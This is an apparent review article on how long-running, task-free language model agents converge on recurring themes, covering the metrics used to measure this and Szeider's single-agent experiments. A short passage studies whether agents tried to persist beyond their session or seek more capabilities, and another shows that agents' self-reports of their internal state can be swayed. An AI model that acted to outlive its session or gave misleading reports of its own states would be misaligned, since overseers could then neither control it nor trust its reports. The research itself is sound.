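# Thematic convergence in long-running unsupervised language model agents

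## Agent loops, and what it means for them to converge

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. An AI agent is a larger program that calls such a model repeatedly. After each call, it carries out any action the model's output specifies, such as a web search or a change to a file, and adds the result to the text for the next call. Most agents do this to finish a job that a person has given them. In some experiments, however, researchers start the loop without a goal and let the model continue from its own earlier output, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. The text then tends to narrow to a few subjects, such as the model's own nature, the building of elaborate systems, or farewells that never end. Thematic convergence is this narrowing of a run's subject matter towards themes that recur across runs or starting points.

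Deployed agents also sometimes lack clear instructions. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, writes that these tendencies could appear during idle periods, ambiguous tasks and recovery from errors.

### From language model to agent loop

In each call, a model works only on the text it receives, called the prompt. The prompt may include instructions, a conversation, documents and the model's own earlier replies. A model's context window is the most text it can handle in one call, input and output together, measured in tokens (words and fragments of words). The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change while the agent runs. So anything in an agent that looks like memory is text that a program has put back into the prompt.

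The usual way to make a model act dates from October 2022, when *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is a passage of reasoning, an action is a command such as a Wikipedia search, and an observation is whatever the command returns. Actions reach outside the model, whereas a thought $\hat{a}_t$ only extends the context, from $c_t$ to $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. An agent that mostly thinks is therefore mostly adding its own words to its own input, which can lead to repetition. Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of failed question-answering runs by hand and found that 47% of the failures were reasoning errors, a category that included runs in which the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

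Commercial agents follow much the same plan. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the user's request to the model, which replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again, so each new prompt begins with the whole previous one. The loop stops when the model produces a final message, and control returns to the user.

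A prompt that only grows will eventually fill the window. One remedy is compaction, in which the program replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how this works in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The model writes a summary that keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops redundant tool output, and work resumes from that summary plus the five most recently used files. Anthropic warns that too aggressive a summary can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. Another remedy is stored memory, meaning notes kept outside the window. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the model a directory of files that it can create, read, update and delete, and that persist between sessions. Without a summary or notes to carry over, each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", as VentureBeat quotes Anthropic.

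### One imaginary agent, three cycles

A task-free agent has no user to report to. In Szeider's design, the text that would have gone to a user becomes "a private note to yourself in the next cycle", and the program immediately calls the model again with that note in the prompt. Every call begins with the same instruction, telling the agent that it has no external task and can do what it wants.

Imagine an agent of this sort with a very small context window, so that only three things can reach the next cycle: the standing instruction, the latest note, and any stored memory that the model opens. (Szeider's agents also received their full message and thought history, so they lost much less.)

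In cycle one, the model lists four things to look into in its reasoning: tides, chess openings, bird migration, and how its own memory store works, which it includes because the instruction mentions one. It writes two paragraphs on migration, saves an entry headed "how birds keep a route", and ends with a note that the next step is to compare how birds store a route with how it stores notes. Tides and chess are now gone, along with any reasoning for setting them aside.

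In cycle two, the model starts from that note, opens the bird entry and writes the comparison. It writes more about stored notes than about birds, because the instruction gives it facts about notes and it gets no new facts about birds. In its closing note, the model asks what continues from one cycle to the next if only the notes survive.

By cycle three, nothing in the prompt mentions birds. The entry is still in the store, but nothing in the note gives the model a reason to open it. The model writes about continuity and identity, and proposes the same topics again in its note.

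No single step in this invented run is strange. Each note carries over a little of what came before, and the standing instruction, the only text repeated unchanged in every cycle, mentions memory and cycles. Szeider's real instruction also tells the agent that it exists in cycles and maintains a database of memories, so it partly prompts a run that turns to those subjects. On a real job, a failed test or a message from a client would probably have interrupted the run by cycle two.

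### Four set-ups

The evidence on convergence comes from four kinds of experiment, and they depart from ordinary deployment in different ways.

The single task-free agent just described has no goal, so its work has no defined end. It also receives little new information, because the tools in Szeider's study connect it only to its own memory and a human operator, who answers messages but usually doesn't start a conversation.

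In self-play, two copies of one model talk to each other. Each copy receives the kind of text it would have written itself, whereas a deployed chatbot's user corrects it, adds new facts and eventually stops replying. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn self-play debates on 20 controversial topics and compared them with mixed play, where the two speakers are different models. The speakers were assigned sides in the main condition, but no condition required them to reach a result.

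Group simulations put several copies of a model in one conversation. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies speak in random order for up to 1,000 rounds with no topic, roles, goals or rewards. Each copy receives a fixed instruction, an identity, the recent dialogue, and passages retrieved from a long-term memory of earlier rounds. The group may not matter much to the outcome. When a single model continued from its own text, the meaning of its output shifted early on and then changed more slowly, as it had with three copies. Groups of agents at work, by contrast, divide up a job. In the arrangement Anthropic describes, a lead agent hands parts of the job to sub-agents, which explore in their own context windows and send back short summaries of their findings.

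A transmission chain works like the children's game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) adapts the method from experiments on human culture. The first model call receives a human-written text and an instruction such as "rephrase", "take inspiration from" or "continue". The next call receives the reworked text and the same instruction, and so on for 50 generations. Each step has a task, but the chain as a whole has no aim. Only the first call receives the original text, whereas an agent on a job can usually reopen the source file. Repeated compaction, an everyday process, is rather like a chain because each summary condenses a history that itself begins with a summary.

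Interest in such loops is recent. Self-prompting agents became widely known in March 2023, when the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a program that split a user's goal into subtasks and prompted GPT-4 with them one after another. Yohei Nakajima's BabyAGI appeared the same year. Users found that AutoGPT could get stuck on one subtask, and they treated this as a fault to fix. In July 2024 Perez and colleagues studied the long-run behaviour itself. In February 2025 Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* that repeated paraphrasing settles into a cycle. The same year, Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" state in conversations between copies of its model Claude Opus 4, and Szeider published his runs of task-free agents. Tacheny (2025) also proposed a geometric framework for agentic loops in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic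 Loops in Large Language Models*. The group and mixed-play studies followed in May and June 2026. By September Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, had found a milder narrowing outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a social network of AI agents that human users configure and steer.

### The vocabulary of attractors

Most of the terms come from dynamical systems theory, the mathematical study of what happens when the same rule is applied repeatedly.

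An attractor is a state or region that a repeated process approaches from many different starting points. A marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so the bottom is the attractor. Its basin is the set of starting points that lead there, which in this case is the whole inside of the bowl. Usage varies, and Ko and Geiping use "attractor-like basins" for the regions where conversations end, which are attractors under these definitions.

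A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. The instruction "put this sentence in capitals" reaches one after a single step.

In a cycle of period two, the process alternates between two states. Wang and colleagues give an example that starts with a sentence about the US Senate filibuster and paraphrases it repeatedly. In the seventh paraphrase the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", and in the eighth it "acts as a protection". The ninth returns to "safeguard" and is almost the same as the seventh.

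Drift is movement that need not lead anywhere in particular. A dinner conversation can pass from the weather to holidays to airports to security queues, with each remark close to the one before but the last far from the first. Tacheny therefore tracks local drift, the change since the previous step, separately from global drift, the change since the start.

Lock-in means that a run settles on a theme because of its own early history. In a simple example, someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, and returns it with another of the same colour. After many draws the proportion of red barely changes, but it may settle near 80% in one urn and near 30% in another, depending on the first few draws. Someone who watched only one urn could easily mistake this for an attractor, because the difference shows only when several urns are compared.

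None of these terms fits a text loop exactly. Tacheny says he redefines them for runs of limited length, which can't show what would happen if the loop ran forever, and for embeddings, the lists of numbers by which software represents a text's meaning. A transmission chain carries one text and can return exactly to an earlier state. An agent that keeps its history has a prompt that grows with every call, so it never has the same input twice. It therefore can't reach a fixed point in the strict sense, and what recurs has to be something looser, such as a subject. An attractor also depends on the instruction being repeated, as well as on the model. Using the same model, Tacheny found that repeated paraphrasing settled into a stable region of meaning, while repeated negation did not settle.

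### Theme, style and wording

A loop's outputs may converge in subject, style or wording, and can converge in one of these without the others. The stuck agents in *ReAct* repeated themselves nearly word for word. Wang and colleagues distinguish that repetition from the cycles they found, in which earlier wordings recur even though the prompt contains only the latest paraphrase, so the model isn't copying them from there. They measured edits to the wording, whereas Tacheny measured meaning and found that it settled under paraphrasing without alternating. The two results are compatible because a sentence can alternate between "safeguard" and "protection" while its meaning stays the same.

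Ko and Geiping's evidence is mainly about style and conduct. Before comparing conversations, they subtract the average embedding for each topic, which removes most of what a debate is about and leaves how each model conducts it. For example, models paired with Claude Haiku picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. This is convergence, but it wouldn't by itself show that a debate about taxes and a debate about zoos end up on the same subject.

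Themes can converge even while the vocabulary grows. In simulations by Kong and colleagues, the vocabulary kept growing to the end while the range of meanings stayed small, so a reader skimming for repeated phrases would have missed the convergence.

### Four claims under one word

"Convergence" in this literature can stand for any of four claims:

1. One run narrows as it goes on.
2. Runs from different starting points end alike.
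3. Repeated runs of one model, from the same start, agree with each other.
4. Different models agree.

These claims are separate. The urn narrows every time, but repeated runs reach different results. Repeated runs can also agree without any narrowing, for example when the experimenter sets the randomness of the model's word choice so low that every run produces nearly the same text from the first line. On Moltbook, Lai and colleagues find some agents that vary their output but resemble their neighbours, and others that keep repeating themselves but differ from their neighbours. Thematic convergence, as defined above, requires the first claim and either the second or the third.

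Each claim also needs its own comparison. To test for narrowing, one compares late text with early text from the same run. Kong and colleagues did this and found that the last 500 rounds stayed close in meaning to the first ten, while the variety of the text fell slightly. These runs stayed near where they started rather than moving towards a distant endpoint. Separate runs also stayed close to each other, but they all began from the same topic-free instruction, so this supports agreement between repeats but doesn't show whether different beginnings would have ended in the same place. Testing that requires varying the beginning, as Perez and colleagues did with 20 human texts and Ko and Geiping did with 20 topics.

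The findings differ most on whether different models converge to the same place. Ko and Geiping report that each model's self-play ends in its own region, and that the distance to the nearest other model's region is greater than the spread of the model's own endpoints. When they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the debates ended in comparable regions. Wang and colleagues, however, found that the two-step cycle persisted when they passed a text among four different models. Those models share a pattern of movement in a tightly constrained task, and models could well have that in common even if their open-ended conversations end in different places.

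## How convergence is measured

A person reading three cycles of an agent loop can notice that a topic, such as birds, has disappeared, but nobody can do this reliably across a thousand cycles and several parallel runs. Most studies therefore convert the text into numbers and compare those, although each number measures something narrower than the word "convergence" suggests.

### Distances between stretches of text

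Developers train an embedding model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number: 384 dimensions in the main analysis by Ko and Geiping, 3,072 in the one by Kong and colleagues. Similar texts give arrows $u$ and $v$ that point in nearly the same direction, and the cosine of the angle between them expresses this as a single number:

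$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. In two dimensions, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8 and so a distance of 0.2. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their distance is 1.

These values have no natural unit, so a distance of 0.2 under one embedding model may mean something quite different under another. Tacheny points out that embedding models tend to place their vectors in a narrow cone, which gives even unrelated texts high similarities. He therefore rescales his figures to match human ratings of sentence pairs.

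Kong and colleagues cut each run into stretches of ten rounds and embed every stretch, which turns a 1,000-round run into 100 arrows, $e_1$ to $e_{100}$. Distance from the opening compares each stretch with the first:

$$D_{\text{open}}(t) = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_1)$$

Distance between adjacent stretches captures the latest movement:

$$D_{\text{step}}(t) = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1})$$

With $n$ parallel runs, one can also take the same stretch from every run and average the distance over all pairs of runs:

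$$D_{\text{runs}}(t) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left[\,1 - \cos(e_{i,t},\, e_{j,t})\,\right]$$

$D_{\text{runs}}$ falls over time when parallel runs converge on each other. If the runs are 0.3 apart in both the first and last stretches, they were alike all along, as one would expect from copies of one model with the same prompt.

### Counting distinct meanings

None of these distances measures how varied the text is within a stretch. An agent that covered the same ten subjects in every stretch would have a small $D_{\text{step}}$ throughout, and so would an agent that covered only one.

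To measure variety, Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted the ecologists' effective number of species. A wood with ten equally common species has ten effective species. If one of the ten accounts for nearly all the trees, the effective number is little more than one. For texts, the calculation starts from an $n \times n$ table $K$ that holds the similarity of every pair, with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$ are never negative and add up to one, and one can think of each as the share of the collection that lies along one independent direction of meaning. The score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy, a quantity that is largest when the shares are equal:

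$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Dividing by $n$ gives the normalised score. Four utterances are enough to show how it behaves:

| Four utterances | Eigenvalues of $K/4$ | Vendi Score | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Every pair has similarity 0.5 | 0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 2.93 | 0.73 |
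| All unrelated | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 1 |

The lowest possible normalised score is $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of texts compared. The length of the texts also affects the score. Kong and colleagues got values near 0.7 from samples of ten 16-token snippets, but an average of 0.25 for models in a separate comparison that used twenty 100-token chunks. Scores from early and late in a run are comparable only if the number and length of the texts stay fixed, as they did in each of those analyses.

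The mean distance over all pairs is a simpler measure of variety and the most common one, but it loses sensitivity as variety grows. For equally common, unrelated subjects, it rises from 0.5 with two subjects to 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight, while the Vendi Score doubles each time. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on simulated data and Wikipedia texts, changing one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly items were spread over them, or how different the categories were. Mean pairwise distance did worse than several alternatives on all three, and different measures could give substantially different scores for the same data. A run can narrow in any of these ways, by dropping themes, concentrating on one theme, or keeping all its themes while they grow more alike. Two studies that both report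 "falling diversity" may therefore have found different kinds of narrowing.

### Why a flat line is ambiguous

In many runs, distance from the opening rises early and then levels off. This plateau does not establish that the run has reached its attractor, because $D_{\text{open}}$ measures only how far a stretch lies from the opening. In thousands of dimensions, a vast range of different points lie at any given distance, and a run could keep moving among them indefinitely without changing the curve.

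If a run opens on bird migration and stays on birds, the curve of its distance from the opening subject is flat and low. If the run leaves birds early and settles on one subject, its own memory, the curve rises and then goes flat. The curve also goes flat if the run keeps cycling through memory, poetry and farewells, provided all three are about equally far from birds.

The other measures can separate these cases. $D_{\text{step}}$ is small for the run that stays on birds and for the one that settles on memory, but it stays large while a run moves between subjects. The Vendi Score falls only if the text inside each stretch becomes less varied. Telling circling from endless wandering requires comparing each stretch with all the earlier ones to find returns to earlier subjects. Long stretches can hide movement between subjects. If a run alternates between two subjects every other round, a ten-round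 stretch blends them, and the run appears not to change subject.

Tacheny combines local and global drift with dispersion, the distance from a group's centre to the text farthest from it. He uses these measures to distinguish contractive loops, which settle in one region, from oscillatory loops, which alternate among several, and exploratory loops, which don't settle. Kong and colleagues likewise write that neither $D_{\text{open}}$ nor $D_{\text{runs}}$ alone is enough to establish semantic collapse.

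### Comparing where models end up

To find out whether each model's self-play ends in a region of its own, Ko and Geiping take the embedding of the last turn of each debate as its endpoint. A model's spread, $W(A)$, is the mean squared distance of its endpoints from their centre $\mu_A$. The distance $d^2(A,B)$ between two models is the mean squared distance over all pairs of one endpoint from each. The basin separation score is the distance to the nearest other model divided by the model's own spread:

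$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

Ko and Geiping read a score above 1 as a sign of separate regions, and all eight models in their table pass, with scores from 1.50 to 4.08. But no model could have failed. The average distance between two clouds of points includes the width of both clouds, so that

$$d^2(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + \|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2$$

and dividing by $W(A)$ always gives at least 1. Two models whose endpoints lay in exactly the same places would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that.

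The gap between the centres, which can be calculated from the published figures, is more informative. For Gemini Flash, which has the highest score, the squared gap to its nearest neighbour is about 0.08, close to its own spread of 0.07. For Grok 4.1, which scores 1.55, the squared gap is about 0.10 and the spread is 0.31, so the neighbour's centre is closer to Grok's centre than a typical Grok endpoint is. Clusters this close together can still be separate in 384 dimensions, so the models may occupy distinct regions, but the score can't establish that they do.

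A silhouette score gives better evidence. It runs from −1 to 1 and compares each endpoint's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Ko and Geiping computed it on a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings and got 0.066 when they grouped endpoints by model and −0.032 when they grouped them by topic. Randomly shuffled labels almost never scored as high as the real model labels, so the choice of model does affect where a debate ends, though only slightly by this measure. A classifier is a more direct test. Kong and colleagues trained one to identify the model from an embedding, and it was right 97% of the time on new runs, compared with 20% for guessing among the five models.

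To measure whether different beginnings lead to the same end, Ko and Geiping divide the spread of one model's text across topics at the last turn by the spread at the first. The spread shrank for three models and grew for five. In the two-dimensional projection, it grew for all eight. Ko and Geiping attribute this at least partly to distortion from the projection, which is a good reason not to judge convergence from a plot.

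### Topic labels and compression

Embedding distance can show that two texts are alike, but not what they are about. In long runs, another language model, called a judge, usually reads the text and names its theme. Kong and colleagues gave two judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 200 pairs of ten-round stretches, without the embedding distances or the names of the models that wrote the text. Each judge described the main topic of each stretch in its own words, then rated each pair for topic overlap from 1 to 3 and similarity of meaning from 1 to 5. Ratings for similarity of meaning fell as embedding distance rose, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72. This supports using embedding distance as a rough guide to similarity of meaning.

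Compression measures a cruder property, the repetition of exact strings. A program such as gzip shrinks a file by replacing a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) defines the compression ratio as the original size divided by the compressed size. A 10,000-byte transcript that shrinks to 2,500 bytes has a ratio of 4. A transcript of the same size that repeats one farewell throughout might shrink to 200 bytes, a ratio of 50. Some papers invert the scale, including *SPA* (2026), a study of how to add knowledge to models, in which lower values mean more repetition. *SPA* also cuts every text to exactly 100 words before scoring it, because length alone affects such scores.

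Compression detects verbatim loops with little computation and no embedding model, but it largely misses a run that keeps paraphrasing itself. Kong and colleagues use a variant that measures how many bytes a new stretch of text adds once the compressor has processed the run's history. Late stretches added fewer bytes for their length than early ones, so they reused more of the earlier text.

Set against the four claims that "convergence" can stand for, the measures line up as follows:

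| Measure | What it compares | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the opening | Late and early text of one run | One run narrows, but only alongside a measure of variety |
| Distance between adjacent stretches | Each stretch and the one before | One run settles, which is part of narrowing |
| Vendi Score, early against late | Variety inside stretches | One run narrows |
| Compression ratio, early against late | Repeated strings | One run narrows in wording |
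| Distance between parallel runs | The same stretch in several runs | Repeated runs agree, or, if the openings differ, different starts end alike |
| Spread across topics, last turn against first | One model's debates on many topics | Different starts end alike |
| Basin separation, silhouette, classifier | Text from different models | Different models agree (clear separation counts against it) |
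| Topic labels | Named subjects | Any of the four, depending on which texts one compares |

Readers need the labels to know which theme a run has reached. If a study reports only distances, they can tell that runs are alike but not whether the runs all turned to, for example, the nature of memory.

### How measurements mislead

The most common problem is having too few runs. With three parallel runs, each run belongs to two of the three pairs, so a single odd run distorts most of the average. Kong and colleagues estimated the standard error of $D_{\text{runs}}$ by leaving out one run at a time, and found it was 0.066 with three runs and 0.033 with six. With three runs per model, as in their main simulations, a difference of 0.1 between two models would be about one standard error of that difference, which is too small to show that the models differ. Longer runs don't fix this, because neighbouring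 stretches of a run share a history and aren't independent observations.

The opening prompt can also introduce the theme. Kong and colleagues call their standard condition topic-free, but they tell each agent, "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules." If ten runs drifted into talk of boundlessness, the prompt would be an obvious possible cause. Researchers can test this by changing the wording and checking whether the theme changes too. Kong and colleagues tried other prompts, including one set in a shared workspace with tables and whiteboards, but they compared the distances and not the themes.

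Embeddings mix subject with style, so two texts may seem close because the same model wrote them in the same manner. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) compares how much each affects the spread of embeddings in French and English. Shared subject can also look like shared authorship. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), a general-purpose embedding model seemed fairly good at recognising which posts came from the same student, probably because students tended to post within one course and so wrote about the same things. It is unsettled how much style embeddings capture. In *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) found that embeddings built for meaning consistently fail at tasks about style, which suggests that they capture little of it. But the classifier that identified the model 97% of the time used embeddings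 of this kind on text from runs with the same standard prompt, so it must have picked up differences in style, subject, or both. Subtracting each topic's average, as Ko and Geiping do, helps when studying style, but a study of themes needs to remove the effect of style instead, or use labels.

Judge models have their own biases. Su and colleagues note that ratings by language models depend on the quality of the annotations and on how the prompt is written. In the study by Kong and colleagues, the two judges gave the same rating for meaning 68% of the time, and they rarely changed their ratings much when the order of the texts was reversed. This shows consistency, but the judges could still share a bias, and each came from the same company as at least one of the models under study. Kong and colleagues therefore also fitted a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together and uses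 neither embeddings nor a judge. It also showed topics narrowing, for every number of topics they tried.

Nonsense output can make the distances misleadingly low or high. When Kong and colleagues set the randomness of word choice very high, the output fell apart into fragments and $D_{\text{runs}}$ dropped close to zero, as it would if the runs had converged. When they trained a model to move away from its own earlier text, separate runs got stuck on different gibberish and $D_{\text{runs}}$ rose. $D_{\text{open}}$ also rose sharply in the trained model, but most of the gain disappeared when they measured from the second stretch instead of the first, because the run had made one early jump and then explored little further. What had happened in these cases was clear only from the transcripts.

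Figures with no baseline are the hardest to interpret. Kong and colleagues counted 3,572 different words in a run by round 500, but calculated that drawing words at random from the run's own word frequencies would have produced 3,382, so the growing vocabulary was weak evidence of novelty. Shuffling is another useful check because it keeps the text but destroys the order. In the compression test, they replaced a run's history with a shuffled copy, a reversed copy, or the history of another run. The advantage of the true history over each substitute grew towards the end of the runs, so the model's general style alone doesn't explain the rising redundancy.

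The human baseline was the distance of comments from the first comment in 1,008 or more Reddit threads. People strayed much further than the models did. Message length explained part of the gap, and adjusting for it cut the average difference from 0.33 to between 0.21 and 0.25. The human curve was also flatter, rising from 0.69 at the second message to 0.75 at the ninety-second, while the models' curve rose from 0.28 to 0.46. By the plateau test alone, the Reddit threads would look more settled than the models.

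## What single agents do when given no task

Szeider's September 2025 study is still the most detailed account of what a lone agent writes about when given no task. Szeider compared whole transcripts and grouped the runs by what the agents did, which produced named themes that distance measures don't provide.

The agents ran in the loop described earlier and had two tools. With one, they could write, read, list, search and delete named entries in a store. With the other, they could send a message to the human operator and wait for the reply. They couldn't browse the web or run code. The standing instruction described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to "proactively choose what to explore". Six models from four companies did three runs each, labelled A to C, and every run lasted ten cycles.

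### Three patterns in eighteen runs

In seven runs the agent gave itself a project and worked through it, which Szeider calls systematic production. In four it ran experiments on its own behaviour (methodological self-inquiry). In the remaining seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature (recursive conceptualization). The split followed the model closely:

| Model | Built projects | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about itself | Messages to operator, per run |
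|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

Eighteen runs is a small sample, but probably enough to show that the choice of model affects what an agent does. Randomly assigning the seven project-building labels among the 18 runs would give two models that label on all six of their combined runs about 0.6% of the time.

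It is harder to judge how consistently each model follows its pattern. Szeider set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, between 0 and 0.2 for every model, so three runs of one model provide less evidence than three independent trials would. Low temperature can't fully explain the consistency, though, because Grok 4 ran at zero and was the only model to show all three patterns. Grok may be a case of lock-in, but three runs are too few to establish that.

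Runs that share a label also resemble each other in different ways. The project-builders were more alike in how they behaved than in their subjects: one o3 run worked on ant colonies, one GPT-5 run built a system for managing personal knowledge, and the Grok run designed emotions as memory functions. The philosophical runs were all about the agent itself, although one Sonnet run compiled a vocabulary for its experiences and one Opus run tested what happens when it forgets things.

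### One run of each kind

The agent in the second o3 run (O3-B) first aimed to "build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", which repeats a phrase from the instruction. By the end of cycle two it had settled on ant colonies and the routing algorithms they inspired, in which simulated ants mark good routes with pheromone so that later ants follow them. In cycles three to five it proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes and wrote out an algorithm. It then analysed a toy case with two routes and connected the idea to reinforcement learning, where such a penalty could steer a program away from dangerous actions. In cycles eight and nine it planned an experiment and wrote the Python script for it. It couldn't run the script, so it spent cycle ten tracing the code by reasoning alone, found four bugs and planned to fix them. The subject narrowed from a general knowledge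 base to the bugs in one script, as any project does.

Gemini-B first asked the operator what it was for. The operator answered that its purpose was unguided exploration, to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to follow its interests, and Gemini-B chose emergence as its first topic. When it asked for examples, the operator gave some and mentioned that emergence in AI is controversial. The agent then began comparing its own situation to consciousness arising from neurons. In cycles six and seven, it combined its notes into a description of itself and designed a test of whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would begin cycle nine by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its self-description instead. It wrote that it had "felt a strong internal pull" to do so, and in cycle ten it switched to predicting broad categories of action.

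Opus-A wrote about itself in the first cycle, saying "I'm simultaneously the experiment and the experimenter," and planned to look at the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship once every plank has been replaced. It then moved to Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules) and Gödel's incompleteness theorems. When the operator questioned the link to Gödel, the agent conceded a "tendency toward aesthetic rather than rigorous connections" and turned to scientific theories, first integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, and then chaos theory. In the last three cycles it took up information, how different creatures perceive different worlds, and game theory. It asked the operator about the win condition of their exchange, and the operator replied, "Not an infinite game since I'm mortal." The agent was discussing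 how finitude creates meaning when the run ended.

Opus kept changing subjects during its run, but it used each new one to write about itself. Embeddings of each cycle might well show the topics changing, even though a reader would say the run kept to one theme.

Szeider also reports that in all 18 runs, no agent asked for more capabilities, tried to persist beyond its session, or wrote negatively about the limits of its tools or about existing in separate cycles. This is only partly reassuring, because the general part of the instruction states that each response leads straight to another cycle and mentions no end, so an agent had little reason to look for a way to continue. Whether an agent wrote negatively is also a matter of judgement. After the remark about mortality, Opus-A wrote that "wasted cycles can't be recovered", which Szeider evidently didn't count as a complaint.

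### Removing the operator

The operator's replies changed what came next in two of these three runs. Sonnet, Opus and Gemini wrote to the operator most often, and they are also the models that mostly wrote about themselves, so Szeider may have been partly observing a conversation. He later did another 18 runs with the same models and operator messages disabled. The self-experiment pattern disappeared, and every run fell into one of the other two patterns, project-building or self-directed philosophy. These two patterns therefore don't need an operator to keep them going.

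He takes the result to mean that self-experiment depends on dialogue. This is plausible, because nearly every step Gemini-B took before its experiment followed an exchange with the operator. But only four of the 36 runs involved self-experiment, and if messaging made no difference, there would still be about a 5% chance of all four being among the 18 original runs.

The self-experiment category was also less stable than the others. Six language models sorted the original transcripts into the three patterns. They matched the assigned label in 97.6% of judgements for project-building and 85.7% for philosophy, but only 45.8% (11 of 24) for self-experiment, which they often took for philosophy. The confusion is understandable, since the Opus run with the forgetting tests counts as philosophy. Some of the disappearance of self-experiment could therefore be due to how the two categories are separated.

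The replication hasn't become part of the standard account. Szeider's lecture slides from March 2026, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, present the original 18 runs without the replication, then describe a different follow-up on whether to believe what agents write about their own states. Each agent had to submit data that would pass a check, but the check rejected every submission with a new requirement, so all 80 runs failed. With each tool call, the agent rated how aversive its state was from 1 to 7, and the ratings rose as the failures accumulated. Some agents also had a tool described as clearing "internal buffers" and restoring equilibrium. It only returned a reassuring sentence, yet ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after an agent used it. A tool with a neutral description had little effect.

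Szeider leaves open whether the ratings were never accurate or whether the soothing words changed some real internal state. Either way, the ratings didn't track the task, which was still impossible. The same caution applies to the task-free transcripts. Gemini-B said it opened its self-description first because of a "strong internal pull", but this fluent explanation is weak evidence of the actual cause.

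### Present from the first cycle

The three patterns look more like starting dispositions than themes the runs gradually approached. If the runs had approached them gradually, the early cycles of different models should have resembled each other and the later ones diverged. Instead, the patterns appeared within the first or second cycle. Opus-A was writing about its own nature in its first reflection, and O3-B had an objective before it had a topic. There is also little sign that the runs became repetitive afterwards, as an alert that Szeider had built in for repetitive reflections rarely went off.

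After cycle ten, Szeider swapped the model while keeping the history, so that each of the six models inherited transcripts written by the others as if they were its own. He then asked each model to rate its conscious experience from 1 (none) to 10 (the full richness of a human mind). Across 108 ratings, the scores depended heavily on which model was rating itself, with GPT-5 averaging 1.6 and Sonnet 6.9 over the same histories. The inherited text also mattered, since Grok rated itself 1.0 with its own histories and 9.3 with Sonnet's. GPT-5 never averaged above 3.7 with any model's histories.

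Unfortunately, the swapped runs stopped at the rating. Another ten cycles could have shown whether GPT-5, given a philosophical history, returns to project work, as an attractor would predict, or continues in the style of that history. Every run began from the same instruction, so the study doesn't test different starting points.

Studies with no loop strengthen the case for dispositions. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models, including o3, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to write about anything they wanted, in any format and style. Each model wrote 20 pieces at temperature 1. A language model then labelled each piece in its own words and described the tone of 336 of the 400 as "contemplative". The most common theme was memory, with 38 pieces, followed by attention, with 28. Silence, presence, stillness and uncertainty were also common.

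Each piece was a single reply, with no earlier output to build on and no instruction that mentioned cycles or a memory store. So repetition may not be the reason an agent in a loop turns to memory and continuity. The pieces converge mainly in tone, though, and the most popular theme accounts for less than a tenth of them. The study also has no human baseline, and people told to write about anything may turn reflective too.

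Wang and colleagues also checked whether the preference holds when there is something else to do. They turned some of the free writing into 20 questions in the style of the website Quora, mixed them with 180 real ones, and had each model choose one of two questions and answer it. Nearly every model preferred the questions derived from free writing to all nine categories of real questions, including troubleshooting and factual lookup. However, these were the only synthetic questions in the set, and the models may have been responding to something else about them.

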